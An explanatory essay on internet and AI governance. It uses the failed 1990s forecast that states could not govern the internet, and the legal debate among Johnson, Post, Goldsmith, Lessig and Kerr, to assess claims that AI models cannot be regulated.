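# What the failed forecast of an ungovernable internet shows about claims that AI cannot be regulated

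## How the internet and AI models reach their users

In the mid-1990s, some lawyers, activists and politicians forecast that states would be unable to govern the internet. *Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996) argued that efforts to control information as it crossed borders were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. The forecast largely failed. States now apply many laws online, though spam, file sharing and encryption software mostly escaped control. Some people now make a similar forecast about artificial intelligence, arguing that AI models are software and that software is too easy to copy for any law to control it. Whether the first forecast's failure should count against the second depends largely on how web pages and AI models reach their users. Both pass through a series of companies and machines before anyone can use them,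 and a state that wants to control either one has to find something along the way that it can act on.

### From publisher to reader

*Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998), a law professor's reply to such forecasts, describes a hypothetical Seattle company, Digitalbook.com, that sells digital books over the web. Two customers buy *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One lives in Singapore, where Goldsmith supposes the law treats the novel as criminal pornography, and the other lives in London, where somebody else owns the copyright. The company sees only the buyers' email addresses and doesn't know that either buyer is abroad.

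To open for business, the company needs a host, a computer that stays connected to the internet and sends pages to other computers that request them. It can run its own or rent space on a hosting company's machines. Other machines find the host by its number, called an Internet Protocol (IP) address. So that people don't have to type the number, the company also registers a domain name, digitalbook.com, which a worldwide directory translates into the number. Each ending, such as .com, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the master list of names with that ending.

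*Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) divides the page's path to the reader into five stages: the source, the source's internet service provider (the company that connects a customer to the network), the "cloud" in the middle, the reader's own provider, and the reader. The host cuts the page into small packets and labels each with the sender's address and the destination's. Machines called routers then pass the packets along, one hop at a time. Zittrain compares this to a town with no post office, where each householder keeps the letters addressed to that house and carries the rest one house closer to their destinations. Nobody supervises the whole route, but the router at any given hop generally belongs to an identifiable firm or institution, because most providers buy service from larger providers, and the large ones in the middle exchange traffic with one another.

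The bookseller depends just as much on two other kinds of business outside this path. Search engines bring in customers who have never heard of the bookseller, and card payments pass through the buyer's bank, a card network and the seller's bank. All these firms are intermediaries, companies whose services others need in order to act online. Some are harder to replace than others. A bookseller who loses one host can usually find another within days, but there are only a few big card networks.

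### Addresses without countries

Telephone numbers used to show where a phone was. As Huston explained in *Where are you?* (2025), every number that began with country code 61 was Australian, and the next digits identified the region and then the local exchange. IP addresses have no such geographic order built in. Engineers designed them so that routers could deliver packets, and a router can do that without any record of which country it is in.

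The point came up in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki*, a 1997 challenge to a New York law against sending indecent material to minors. The federal judge, Loretta Preska, found that most internet addresses contained "no geographic clues" and that the clues in the rest could mislead. One law professor kept using a guest account at a Californian university while in New Jersey. A witness demonstrating the internet in the New York courtroom received an email from a colleague who thought she was writing to Cincinnati. Domain names were not much better as evidence of location. Johnson and Post pointed out that the owner of a .uk name could move the machine abroad, or attach the name to a different machine somewhere else, without changing the name.

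An IP address does not inherently indicate a place, but the records and measurements surrounding it can give clues to one. *An Investigation of Geographic Mapping Techniques for Internet Hosts* (Padmanabhan and Subramanian, 2001) asked whether someone could build a service to work out the location. One of its techniques looked for hints in the names of nearby machines. Another timed signals from computers in known locations, since a signal that has further to go usually takes longer.

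Companies now sell such maps. According to Huston, a map-maker starts with the official registers of who holds each block of addresses, which include a country for each holder, then adds network operators' published lists of where their customers are, and refines the result with timing measurements. A social media company can use the map to guess whether a user is in Australia, where a rule in force since December 2025 keeps under-16s off certain platforms. But someone who connects through a virtual private network, a relay that passes traffic on from another place, appears to be wherever the relay is. Johnson and Post predicted this workaround in 1996, but gave less thought to how many people would never bother with it.

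### From chips to user

Almost anyone with a computer could write a web page, but building a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Very few companies can make these chips or the things they are made from. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with an index that competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market, so four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500 and a monopolist gives 100² = 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

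A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that stage scores the full 10,000. One firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require, for a score of 8,100, which is 90². Three firms supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory, which scores 4,174. Scores are lower closer to the user, at 1,410 for cloud computing and about 1,150 for the use of leading models, which a dozen providers share. High scores are a reason to look for a chokepoint, meaning a stage that most of an activity must pass through, run by a few parties that a state can reach and that are hard to replace. They don't establish that a chokepoint exists, because the index counts suppliers and leaves out whose law binds them. Akimitsu concludes that American competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers, because they are in foreign or state hands, and that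 governments contest them with export controls and industrial policy instead.

The finished chips go into data centres. These cost so much to build that many AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explained in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Some developers run their own data centres. People in the field use the word "compute" for both the computing power and the chips that supply it.

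Developers use compute first for training. A model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. To train a language model, the developer's software feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming. Further rounds of training then shape how it responds to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

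Training leaves the developer with the model weights, which are files of numbers. Running the model means loading those numbers onto chips and calculating an answer to what the user typed. A single answer costs very little compared with training, but a popular service handles so many requests that it needs data centres too.

From here the model can reach the public in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and the user never holds a copy. The user's question travels over the internet through the same five stages as the bookseller's page, the model runs in the data centre, and the answer comes back. The provider can close an account, change how the model behaves or withdraw it.

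With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download. Most such developers put them on Hugging Face, a website that held more than 200,000 text-generating models when Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote *Beyond the Binary*. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and much of the code. An outsider therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but can run it, copy it and train it further, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through cloud companies that run copies for paying customers. This is much like using a hosted model, and a state could act on the cloud company in the same way, but doing so would not affect the other copies.

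### What a state can get hold of

A legislature can claim authority over anybody. Goldsmith observed that Tobago could pass a law claiming to bind the whole world, but the law would have effect only as far as Tobago could enforce it. In general, a state can enforce its law against people who are present or have assets in its territory, people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment, and people whom another state will hand over. These people are within the state's enforcement reach, which can be narrower than the scope of its statutes.

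Johnson and Post, who thought the internet ungovernable, agreed. They wrote that a foreign government would need physical control over the people who run a business in Brazil to punish it, and that Brazil keeps that power for itself. They disagreed with Goldsmith about how often the internet would put the responsible person beyond a government's reach.

Some early cases suggest that this happened less often than the technology seemed to allow. *Be Careful What You Ask For* (Zittrain, 2003) describes HavenCo, a company that rented out servers on Sealand, a Second World War anti-aircraft platform off the British coast whose owner claimed it as a sovereign nation. Data stored there may well have been beyond the reach of any government, but governments could still reach the customers unless they moved to the platform. HavenCo also banned spam, hacking and child pornography as US law defines it.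 Zittrain suspected that one reason was that the platform's internet connection had to come from providers whom nearby governments could pressure.

A government can also reach people abroad through a local office or an intangible asset. The Canadian firm iCraveTV retransmitted television over the internet, which was arguably legal in Canada at the time. Broadcasters could sue it in the United States because it had an office in Pittsburgh and an executive who lived there, and it shut down soon after an early loss in court. An Austrian who registers a .com name only for use in Austria may have to answer a trademark claim in Virginia, because the company that runs the .com registry is there and an American statute lets the trademark owner sue over the name itself.

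Laws and regulations "bear on the actors" who directly control a network, as Clark wrote in *Control point analysis* (2012), so governments seldom act on the network itself. Companies are usually easier to find than individuals. A provider has an address and a legal department, and Zittrain thought it simpler to engage than any one of its subscribers. This advantage disappears when the provider is abroad. Pressure on mainstream firms can also drive an activity to obscure hosts that users can still reach with a click.

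The table shows where a company or a physical object stands in each chain, but it simplifies somewhat. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that the organisations behind AI form a network rather than a line, and one firm may appear at several steps.

| Step | Web page | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it | Any author with an ordinary computer | Company: developer. Objects: chips, data centre | Company: developer. Objects: chips, data centre |
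| Keeping it | Company: host. Object: server | Company: developer or cloud company. Object: data centre | Company: repository such as Hugging Face. After download, anyone |
| Finding it | Companies: registry, search engine | Company: provider's website or app | Company: repository |
| Carrying it | Companies: internet providers. Objects: routers, cables | Companies: internet providers, at every use | Companies: internet providers, for the download only |
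| Paying for it | Companies: banks, card network | Companies: banks, card network | Usually free to download |
| Using it | Object: reader's computer | Company: provider runs the model for each request | Object: user's own chips, or a cloud company's |

Making a web page takes almost no physical equipment, so states that wanted to govern the web had to rely mainly on regulating the companies between a page and its readers. Training a leading AI model requires a data centre full of scarce chips, which a state can look for before the model exists. The state loses much of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights, because deleting them from the repository does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

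Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and how many depends on the model. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten text-generating models downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. The small ones run on a laptop, but the largest need hardware that most people would have to rent, which means relying on a cloud company again.

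## The 1990s argument that states could not govern the internet

Much of the legal debate about the forecast started from "Law and Borders", in which Johnson and Post, two American lawyers, reasoned from four premises to a conclusion in two parts:

1. Acts on the internet have no location.
2. The traffic crossing borders is too great for a government to inspect.
3. Users can make themselves appear to be somewhere else.
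4. If one state may regulate a website because its residents can open it, so may every other state.
5. Therefore territorial control of the internet is futile, and states should defer to the rules that its users make for themselves.

The premise about location concerned effects as well as addresses. In the physical world, most activities affect people nearby, and the effects fade with distance. Johnson and Post argued that a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a site in Belgium or Belize that they can also open. Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups in which each machine copied messages to the next, had no central computer.

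As evidence that states could not police online traffic, Johnson and Post noted that US customs officials had "generally given up". Officers inspected physical goods but claimed no right to make anyone declare what came in by modem. Johnson and Post also thought any filter would fail because a determined user could reconfigure a connection to look foreign. Their premise that if one state may regulate the internet, all may, came from disputes under way at the time. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over gambling on foreign web pages that Minnesotans could open, and New Jersey's securities regulator claimed the right to shut down any offending page accessible from the state. Johnson and Post replied that, on that reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every website would have to obey all the world's laws at once.

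They added the qualification about countries in global commerce because they thought every government faced a choice. If it couldn't pick out particular material at the border, it could either outlaw the internet and lose the trade or try to impose its rules on the whole network. They compared such a government to a medieval lord who must either keep the silk merchants out or claim jurisdiction over the known world. Filtering could in principle let a country keep the trade and block some unwanted material, but they expected it to fail too.

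Johnson and Post expected the operators and users of each online place to write its rules and enforce them by controlling who could log in. Anyone who disliked the rules could go elsewhere. States already let churches, clubs and stock exchanges make many of their own rules, and Johnson and Post wanted the same treatment for online places, so long as a place's rules didn't seriously harm the vital interests of people who never visited it.

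### Cannot and ought not

The article argues both that states cannot govern the internet and that they should not. Its opening lines describe electronic communication as undermining the feasibility and the legitimacy of laws based on geography, and its last sentence predicts that the law of cyberspace "will not, could not, and should not" be the same as territorial law. The first claim is a forecast that events can refute. Successful enforcement does not refute the second, which is a judgement about legitimacy, because a government might censor the web very effectively and be wrong to do so.

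Heavy traffic and disguised users are reasons to think that a state would fail if it tried to regulate the internet. The worry that every state may regulate if one may is a reason to think that none should, though it wouldn't stop any of them from trying. The internet's lack of location supports both claims, because it makes the responsible person hard to find and gives no state a better right than any other to judge what that person did.

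The advice to defer is slightly at odds with the claim of futility. Johnson and Post based it on comity, the practice by which one country gives effect to another's laws out of respect and convenience. They asked governments for "a significant degree of restraint", though a government with no power over the internet would have nothing to restrain. The two claims are compatible, since a doomed attempt at control can still do damage. But the amount of space the article gives to deference suggests that Johnson and Post thought governments could do rather more than the word "futile" implies.

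### Barlow, Gilmore, May and Clinton

Most people who heard the forecast probably heard it as a slogan. In *Internet Censorship*, a book review, the security expert Schneier (2008) recalled the best known of these slogans, John Gilmore's remark about censorship, and added "we believed him".

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in Davos on 8 February 1996. President Clinton had signed a telecommunications law that day that restricted indecent material online. The *Declaration* (Barlow, 1996) made the two claims in a single sentence, saying that governments had "no moral right to rule us" and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". Barlow named seven countries, including China, Germany and the United States, that were putting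 up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", and predicted that the posts would not last long.

Barlow offered less argument than Johnson and Post for the claim about enforcement. His main reason was that people online have no bodies, so nobody can coerce them physically. Near the end, however, he conceded that they would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This undermines most of his argument, because everyone who posts online has a body somewhere. By 2004 Barlow was saying of his earlier optimism that "we all get older and smarter" (Internet Hall of Fame, *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, 2015).

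John Gilmore, another founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that "the Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Quote Investigator's *The Net Interprets Censorship As Damage and Routes Around It* (2021) traces the remark in print to September 1993, when Howard Rheingold credited it to Gilmore in a book about online communities. *Time* magazine repeated it that December. Where Gilmore first said it is still unknown. He told Reagle (*Internet Quotation Appendix*, 1999) that he had never found the occasion but believed, as everyone else did, that the words were his. Rheingold later remembered Gilmore denying the remark, according to a mailing-list post (O'Toole, *The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it*, 2021). However, Gilmore's own website lists it among his sayings.

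In a 2007 Giganews interview titled *John Gilmore*, Gilmore explained that the phrase was about Usenet. A Usenet machine might receive messages from three neighbours. If one neighbour dropped a message because of its subject, the message still arrived from the other two, just as it would if the first had run out of disk space. The phrase described Usenet accurately, but it describes the web poorly. Gilmore noted on his website, as Quote Investigator reports, that the internet's packet routing recovers when a whole node shuts down but does not "redirect around selective censorship". If a router discards only the traffic from one banned address, neighbouring machines still detect it as working. A web page also usually sits on one host, so if the host deletes it there may be no other copy. Gilmore has since said that the phrase now covers people who deliberately copy material under threat. In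 that sense, whether it holds depends on how many people care enough to make copies, which varies a great deal from one banned item to another.

Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, based his argument on secrecy. He wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1992) in 1988 and posted it in November 1992 to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for encryption enthusiasts. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange messages that nobody else can read. May predicted that people would combine it with relays that hid where a message came from, so that they could trade and make contracts without learning each other's legal names. He expected governments to lose much of their ability to tax and control business as a result. He thought this would become "essentially unstoppable" over the next ten years, and accepted that it would also allow markets in stolen secrets and assassinations. Around 1996 his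 emails carried the line "National borders aren't even speed bumps on the information superhighway", which Reagle found in many archives.

May's forecast is harder to answer than the others, because a state that can't identify either party has nobody to punish, wherever the parties live. But it holds only if both parties take the trouble to hide and the whole deal stays inside the encrypted channel. A buyer who wants a parcel has to give an address, and a seller who wants to pay rent has to turn the proceeds into ordinary money.

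In a speech in Washington on 8 March 2000, President Clinton urged Congress to give China permanent normal trading status as it joined the World Trade Organization. According to the official transcript, Clinton (2000), *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, he said that China had been trying to crack down on the internet, wished it good luck, and called the effort "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He added that the number of internet addresses in China had gone from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". His view was close to the qualification in "Law and Borders", since he too supposed that a country had to choose between joining world trade and controlling the network. China joined the trade organisation in 2001 and kept its controls.

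### Goldsmith's reply

In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith argued that the "regulation skeptics", his name for Johnson, Post and those who agreed with them, had made three errors. He said they exaggerated the difference between online transactions and other cross-border transactions, overlooked the distinction between laws that people can contract out of and laws that they cannot, and underestimated the legal and technical tools that states already had.

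The first error came partly from an old view of law, in which the only proper law for an event is that of the place where it happens. American courts had abandoned that view by the middle of the twentieth century. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers that had refused certain business. English law allowed what they had done in England, but their refusal had substantial effects in the United States. Several states may therefore have a legitimate claim over one act, and lawyers manage the overlap as best they can. Goldsmith thought selling a book over the web raised the same sort of problem as selling one by post.

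Goldsmith's invented Seattle bookseller, Digitalbook.com, sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to the buyer in Singapore, where the book is illegal, but has no staff or money there. An American court would probably refuse to enforce a Singaporean judgment that went against American policy. Extradition is also unlikely, because modern treaties generally require the act to be a crime in both countries. So although Singapore's law may apply to the sale, the company can ignore it until an executive travels to Singapore or the firm moves assets there. Goldsmith used this limit on enforcement to answer the fear that every website would have to obey every country's laws, since very few states can enforce their laws against most websites.

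Goldsmith answered the sceptics that even when a company beyond Singapore's reach goes on selling, Singapore can act on people and equipment at home. It can punish the buyer, make local internet providers block the site, or regulate the banks that handle the payment. By 1998 Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates were already routing internet access through filtered servers. A skilled user could get past such measures, but they add friction, meaning expense, delay or effort that stops most people without making the act impossible. Goldsmith pointed out that fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake identity cards and that nobody concludes drinking ages are useless.

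The London sale shows the difference between default and mandatory law. Digitalbook.com and its English customer could agree to settle a contract dispute under Washington State law, because much contract law is default law, which applies only if the parties haven't chosen something else. They could not contract out of England's mandatory consumer protection rules, which apply whatever the parties want. The novel's English copyright owner has agreed to nothing and may never have used the internet. Self-rule suits a group whose members affect only one another. Johnson and Post had made an exception for harm to outsiders, but they treated it as marginal. Goldsmith's list of what people do online includes fraud, defamation, price-fixing and copyright infringement, all of which can hurt people who never joined the group, so the exception covers most of what states wanted to regulate.

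The company could still object that it didn't know where its buyers were. Goldsmith thought this mattered only as long as finding out was expensive. In 1998 a website could ask customers to prove their location by telephone or fax. He admitted that many people would consider this an unacceptable burden, but he expected the cost to fall. If Digitalbook.com could cheaply keep the novel out of Singapore, he saw nothing unfair in holding the company to Singapore's law.

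A case from 1995 gave some support to both sides. That December, two months before Barlow's Declaration, Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with offices, staff and servers in Germany, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe blocked the groups worldwide because it could not yet separate German customers from the rest. Sceptics often cited the case to show that one state's law spills over onto everyone else. Goldsmith described what happened next. CompuServe gave its German users blocking software and began looking for a way to filter in Germany alone, prosecutors indicted one of its executives for not having done so, and the German parliament made access providers liable if they knew of illegal content and failed to use "technically possible and reasonable" means to block it. Customers elsewhere had a grievance,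 since they lost access to material that was legal where they lived, but the worldwide block was also clear evidence that a state could make an internet company obey.

Goldsmith claimed less than some of his readers have said he did. He argued that states could regulate the internet and had the jurisdiction to do so, but he expressly did not argue that any particular regulation was a good idea. He also called filtering technology "still relatively crude" and said that whether a rule raised costs enough to work was a factual question whose answer varied by field. In 1998, he had shown that the premises of the case against regulation didn't prove it impossible, but whether states would succeed was still open. The evidence for that came later, some of it from a French court's order against Yahoo in 2000 and much of it in the book Goldsmith wrote with Tim Wu in 2006.

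### Lessig on rewriting the code

Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, had disputed the idea of cyberspace as a separate place even earlier. In *The Zones of Cyberspace*, published in the same year and the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review* as "Law and Borders", Lessig (1996) wrote that people in cyberspace are "also here", sitting at a screen, eating chips and ignoring the phone. By then, German prosecutors had been acting for months on the assumption that states could govern the internet.

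Lessig made his larger argument in *Code*, first published in 1999. The revised edition, *Code Version 2.0* (Lessig 2006), argues that cyberspace "has no 'nature'" and has only code, meaning the software and hardware that make it work as it does. An observer in 1995 would have been right that websites couldn't identify their visitors or determine where they lived. The mistake was to treat this as a permanent fact about the internet, because it depended on the code then in use, which programmers could change.

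Lessig used pornography as an example in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, while a website of the 1990s could not, but that was a result of how the code was written. A browser could signal to the site that the user was a child, or the site could require proof that the user was an adult, and a legislature could mandate either one. Lessig expected commerce to produce much of the identification technology before any legislature acted, because sellers want to know who is paying them. Governments could then use the systems that companies had built.

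Lessig cared as much about liberty online as Barlow did, but worried that people who believed the internet was free by nature would not defend it while companies and governments changed it. He also knew that some users could get around almost any restriction. Johnson and Post had concluded from this that control would fail. Lessig, however, wrote in *The Laws of Cyberspace* that hackers might choose whether to obey the code, "but hackers are special", and everybody else has to live with it.

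How widely the argument applies depends on who controls the code. A state can order a company to put an age check on its website, and visitors cannot remove it. But if people run an open-source program on their own machines, an age check in it lasts only until somebody publishes a version without it.

### Post on scale

Post continued to defend his position, first in a 2000 review of *Code* titled "What Larry Doesn't Get". Two years later, *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (Post, 2002) disputed Goldsmith's statement that online activity is "functionally identical" to dealings by mail, telephone or smoke signal. Post agreed that selling one book to one customer in Singapore raises no harder legal question online than offline. But he argued that a very large number of such sales may differ in kind from one sale, as an avalanche differs from a clump of earth rolling downhill.

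A copyright case from 1995 gave him an example of a rule that worked well enough for photocopiers but became absurd when applied to a network that copies everything. Dennis Erlich, a critic of the Church of Scientology, posted works by its founder to a Usenet group through a company called Netcom. Netcom's machines automatically copied the messages and passed them on, as every other Usenet machine did. Copyright law at the time forbade unauthorised copying whether or not the copier knew about it, so on a straightforward reading Netcom had infringed, and so had every other Usenet server in the world. Judge Ronald Whyte found that this result "does not make sense" and held that Netcom was not liable for direct infringement.

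Post thought Goldsmith's central principle, that a state may regulate foreign acts that have substantial effects on its territory, would break down in the same way. He asked readers to imagine a map of the world with a point of light for every event that affects somebody in Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the light would have been in and around Singapore. In 1950 more would have been elsewhere, but a viewer could still have picked out the country's borders. On a map of online events in 2002, the lights would be scattered almost at random. A principle that had seldom reached across borders would now do so in nearly every case, and people everywhere would find themselves under laws they had no part in making. Post saw this as a reason to reconsider the principle, because he held that a government's authority comes from the consent of the people it governs.

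He also answered the charge that lawyers had dealt with such problems before. He imagined two law professors talking on a New York street corner around 1900. One says the telegraph will force the courts to rethink jurisdiction. The other replies that a telegram is functionally identical to a letter and that settled law forbids California to regulate acts outside its borders. The second professor was wrong, and the modern rule that Goldsmith called settled arose because the world had changed in the way the first professor described.

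I think most of this succeeds as far as it goes, but it is almost entirely an argument about legitimacy.

Post did not return to the claim that territorial control is futile or answer Goldsmith's point that a state can enforce its law against only a few of the people it claims to bind. Most of the lights on his map stand for people Singapore will never be able to punish. In the Netcom case, an American court also adjusted a rule so that it would work on the internet, which is hard to count as evidence that territorial law doesn't work there.

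### Which premises were sound

Johnson and Post's premise that online acts have no location was false as stated. They were right that an internet address doesn't specify a country and that a website's effects don't fade with distance. But the people, companies and machines involved all had physical locations, and as Lessig predicted, programmers found ways to estimate them.

Those who argued that states could not govern the internet were right that no customs service could read all the traffic, then or later. This supports their conclusion only if governments have to inspect messages one at a time, and Goldsmith listed several ways of governing that don't require that. A bank can refuse payments to a gambling site without reading anyone's email. Goldsmith added that growing traffic can make governments try harder, as it had when the internet made gambling easy and American authorities began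 to take online gambling seriously.

People could disguise themselves online in 1996 and still can, so a state usually can't stop a determined person. That makes regulation futile only if a law must stop determined people to succeed. Few laws meet that standard, but it is the right one for some purposes, because a single leaked copy of a secret may do all the harm the law was meant to prevent.

If one state may regulate a website because its residents can open it, then every state may, and nobody in the exchange really refuted this. The argument failed as a prediction that every site would have to obey every law, because each state can enforce its laws against only a narrow set of sites. The prediction holds much better for companies with staff and money in many countries, as CompuServe found. These companies face conflicting laws because so many states can govern them.

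The advice that states should defer to self-rule never depended on states being powerless, so the failure of the forecast doesn't count against it. Goldsmith weakened the advice by showing how much online activity harms outsiders, but Post's complaint about people living under laws they never consented to still needs an answer. Arguments about whether states should regulate can also restrain governments. In 1997, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down part of the indecency law that had provoked Barlow's Declaration, ruling that that part violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

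## How far law came to work online, and how much obedience a law needs

In 2006, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in their book *Who Controls the Internet?* that events had refuted the forecasts made ten years earlier by Barlow and by Johnson and Post. They argued that national governments still control much of what happens online because they can use physical force against people and property on their territory. Such coercion, they wrote, "remains far more important than anyone expected". They also thought the internet was becoming "bordered", meaning that what people could see and do on it depended more and more on the country they were in.

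*Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), a review of the book, summarised the nine stories the book relies on. In some, companies yielded to legal pressure. Yahoo withdrew auctions of Nazi goods after a French court order put its French assets at risk. Joseph Gutnick, an Australian businessman, sued the American publisher Dow Jones in Australia over an article on its American servers. The Australian High Court held that defamation happens where the reader downloads the material, and Dow Jones paid A$180,000 in damages and A$400,000 to settle the case.

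Some people had expected to manage without the state. The auction site eBay began in 1995 by relying on trust between its users. As it grew, it hired a security staff of 800 who worked closely with the police, and it stayed out of Russia because Russian courts did not reliably enforce contracts. Jon Postel, a computer scientist, had run the internet's naming system since 1977 under a Defense Department contract. In 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional root servers, the machines at the top of the worldwide directory of names, to treat his own server as the master. All eight agreed. A White House official then threatened to sue Postel and his employer, and the government quickly regained its authority.

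Kerr accepted that these stories disproved the claim that law cannot work online at all, but he doubted that many people still believed it. He thought the book left out the harder question of when law works and when it fails.

### Nine stories on the other side

Kerr imagined another book with the same title and nine stories in which the law had failed. Outsiders frequently attacked every computer on the internet, but in 2004 US prosecutors charged only 94 people under the main federal hacking statute. About two-thirds of all email was unwanted advertising and about 1 percent was viruses and other malicious software, but prosecutions for sending them were extremely rare. Millions of Americans gambled online, although it was illegal in every state, and about 2,000 sites took in some $6 billion. File sharing remained very common despite the record companies' lawsuits.

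Four more of his stories were about people who were hard to identify or reach. Sophisticated traders in child abuse images had little fear of the police, the Russian mafia ran large hacking operations with impunity, and anyone could send threats from an anonymous account. In 2000 Onel de Guzman released the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines. It did billions of dollars of damage worldwide, but the Philippines had no law against releasing a virus, so it could not extradite him.

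Some of this is weak evidence that technology defeats law. De Guzman escaped because of a gap in Philippine law, which the legislature could fill. The figure of 94 defendants reflects how many cases prosecutors brought, and with a larger staff they might have brought many more. But Kerr persuasively criticized Goldsmith and Wu's choice of examples. Several involved large companies, which are easy to find and sue. Few countries outside dictatorships were likely to copy China's filtering. In some other examples, such as copyright, the law needed only modest obedience to succeed.

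### Kerr's four factors

Kerr proposed that a law's success online depends on whom it regulates, how much compliance it needs, which side is ahead in the technical contest, and how much money and political support enforcement requires.

Businesses are generally easier to regulate than individuals, partly because they usually have money to pay a judgment. Ordinary members of the public are easier to regulate than dedicated wrongdoers, who look for ways around the obstacles that stop most people. The internet's population had changed in the state's favour. In 1985 about 20,000 Americans made up some 90 percent of all users, and Kerr thought Barlow and others had mistaken the habits of a small, like-minded community for the nature of the network. By 2005 more than 200 million Americans were online, but they made up only about 17 percent of users. Most of the newcomers presumably had no great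 wish to evade the law.

The technical contest goes back and forth. Copyright owners put digital locks on their works, users wrote programs that broke the locks, and the owners persuaded Congress to ban the programs. Kerr therefore thought people could judge an online law accurately only for the near term. That limit applies to both his own list and Goldsmith and Wu's.

Kerr contrasted lawsuits, a fairly modest response, with China's decision to rebuild its network around censorship. China's approach achieved the most complete compliance but placed an extremely heavy burden on its society and economy. A democracy may have the same technical means but lack the votes to use them, so a state's failure to control something doesn't show that control was impossible.

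It is fairly easy to predict whether a law will work when all four factors point the same way. A law is most likely to work if it applies to businesses, needs only partial compliance and uses cheap measures that voters will accept. It is least likely to work if it must stop nearly all of a group of dedicated wrongdoers by means that nobody will pay for. Kerr claimed only that the factors were "modestly helpful". He did not say how to weigh them against each other, and he expected the law's effectiveness to rise and fall in cases between these extremes.

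### The compliance threshold

In the 1990s, both sides of the argument often spoke as if a law either worked or didn't. Kerr replied that there is "no absolute measure of success", since laws have different goals. A rule's compliance threshold is the share of people who must obey it for it to achieve its purpose.

An invented example shows how much the level of obedience a law needs can vary. Suppose a million people would casually copy films if copying were easy, and a rule adds enough friction to stop 95 percent of them. The other 50,000 carry on, but the studios still sell enough to keep making films, so copyright survives. Now suppose 20 people are determined to carry out a catastrophic attack. The same friction stops only half of them, because they are willing to spend months getting around it, and the remaining ten may be enough to cause a disaster.

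The attackers are harder to deter, and the rule against them also has to stop a much larger share of them. If each copier costs the studios $20 a year and the studios can bear losses of $5 million, they can tolerate 250,000 copiers, so the rule needs to stop only 75 percent of the million. In general, if *N* people want to break a rule, each would do harm *h*, and society can bear a total harm of *H*, the threshold, or share the rule must stop, is 1 − *H*/(*N* × *h*). If even one successful attack is more than society can bear, the rule has to stop all 20 attackers. Stopping 19 would match the 95 percent success rate for the films but still leave one attacker free to act. The formula treats each person's harm as separate, which is wrong where one person's copy can supply thousands of others.

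Kerr compared American copyright with Chinese censorship. Copyright holders need only sell enough to have a reason to keep creating, but he thought the censors would fail if millions of people got around the filters. He may have overestimated how much obedience the censors needed. China had more than 100 million internet users in 2005, so three million evaders would have been less than 3 percent of them. Three million would be far too many if the government wanted to keep a fact entirely secret, but 97 percent compliance might work very well if it only wanted to keep most citizens from hearing about a protest in time to join it.

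### The law against spam

Spam is the item on Kerr's list that most people have experienced. In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, sent an advertisement for help with the US green card lottery to more than 5,500 Usenet groups. Spam then spread through email. By 2003, according to Coyne's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), 36 states had passed laws against it. Smith (2006), in *Spam*, a report for Congress, put the number at 38. Coyne counted 22 that required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line and 26 that let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest, by forbidding commercial email to anyone who had not agreed to receive it.

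California's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. Smith reported that many observers saw that deadline as one reason Congress hurried to pass a milder federal law, the CAN-SPAM Act, before the end of 2003. The Senate first approved the act by 97 votes to 0 and the House by 392 to 5, and President George W. Bush signed it on 16 December. It took effect on the day California's law would have.

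The Act let companies send commercial email until the recipient objected. They had to identify themselves accurately, avoid deceptive subject lines, include a postal address and stop within ten business days of a request. The Act also overrode state laws written specifically for commercial email, except where those laws prohibited falsehood or deception. One reason Congress gave in the statute, codified as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), was that the state laws differed and "an electronic mail address does not specify a geographic location", so an honest business couldn't tell which of them to obey. Congress moved power from the states to the federal government on the basis of the same fact that Johnson and Post had used to argue that governments should leave the internet to its users.

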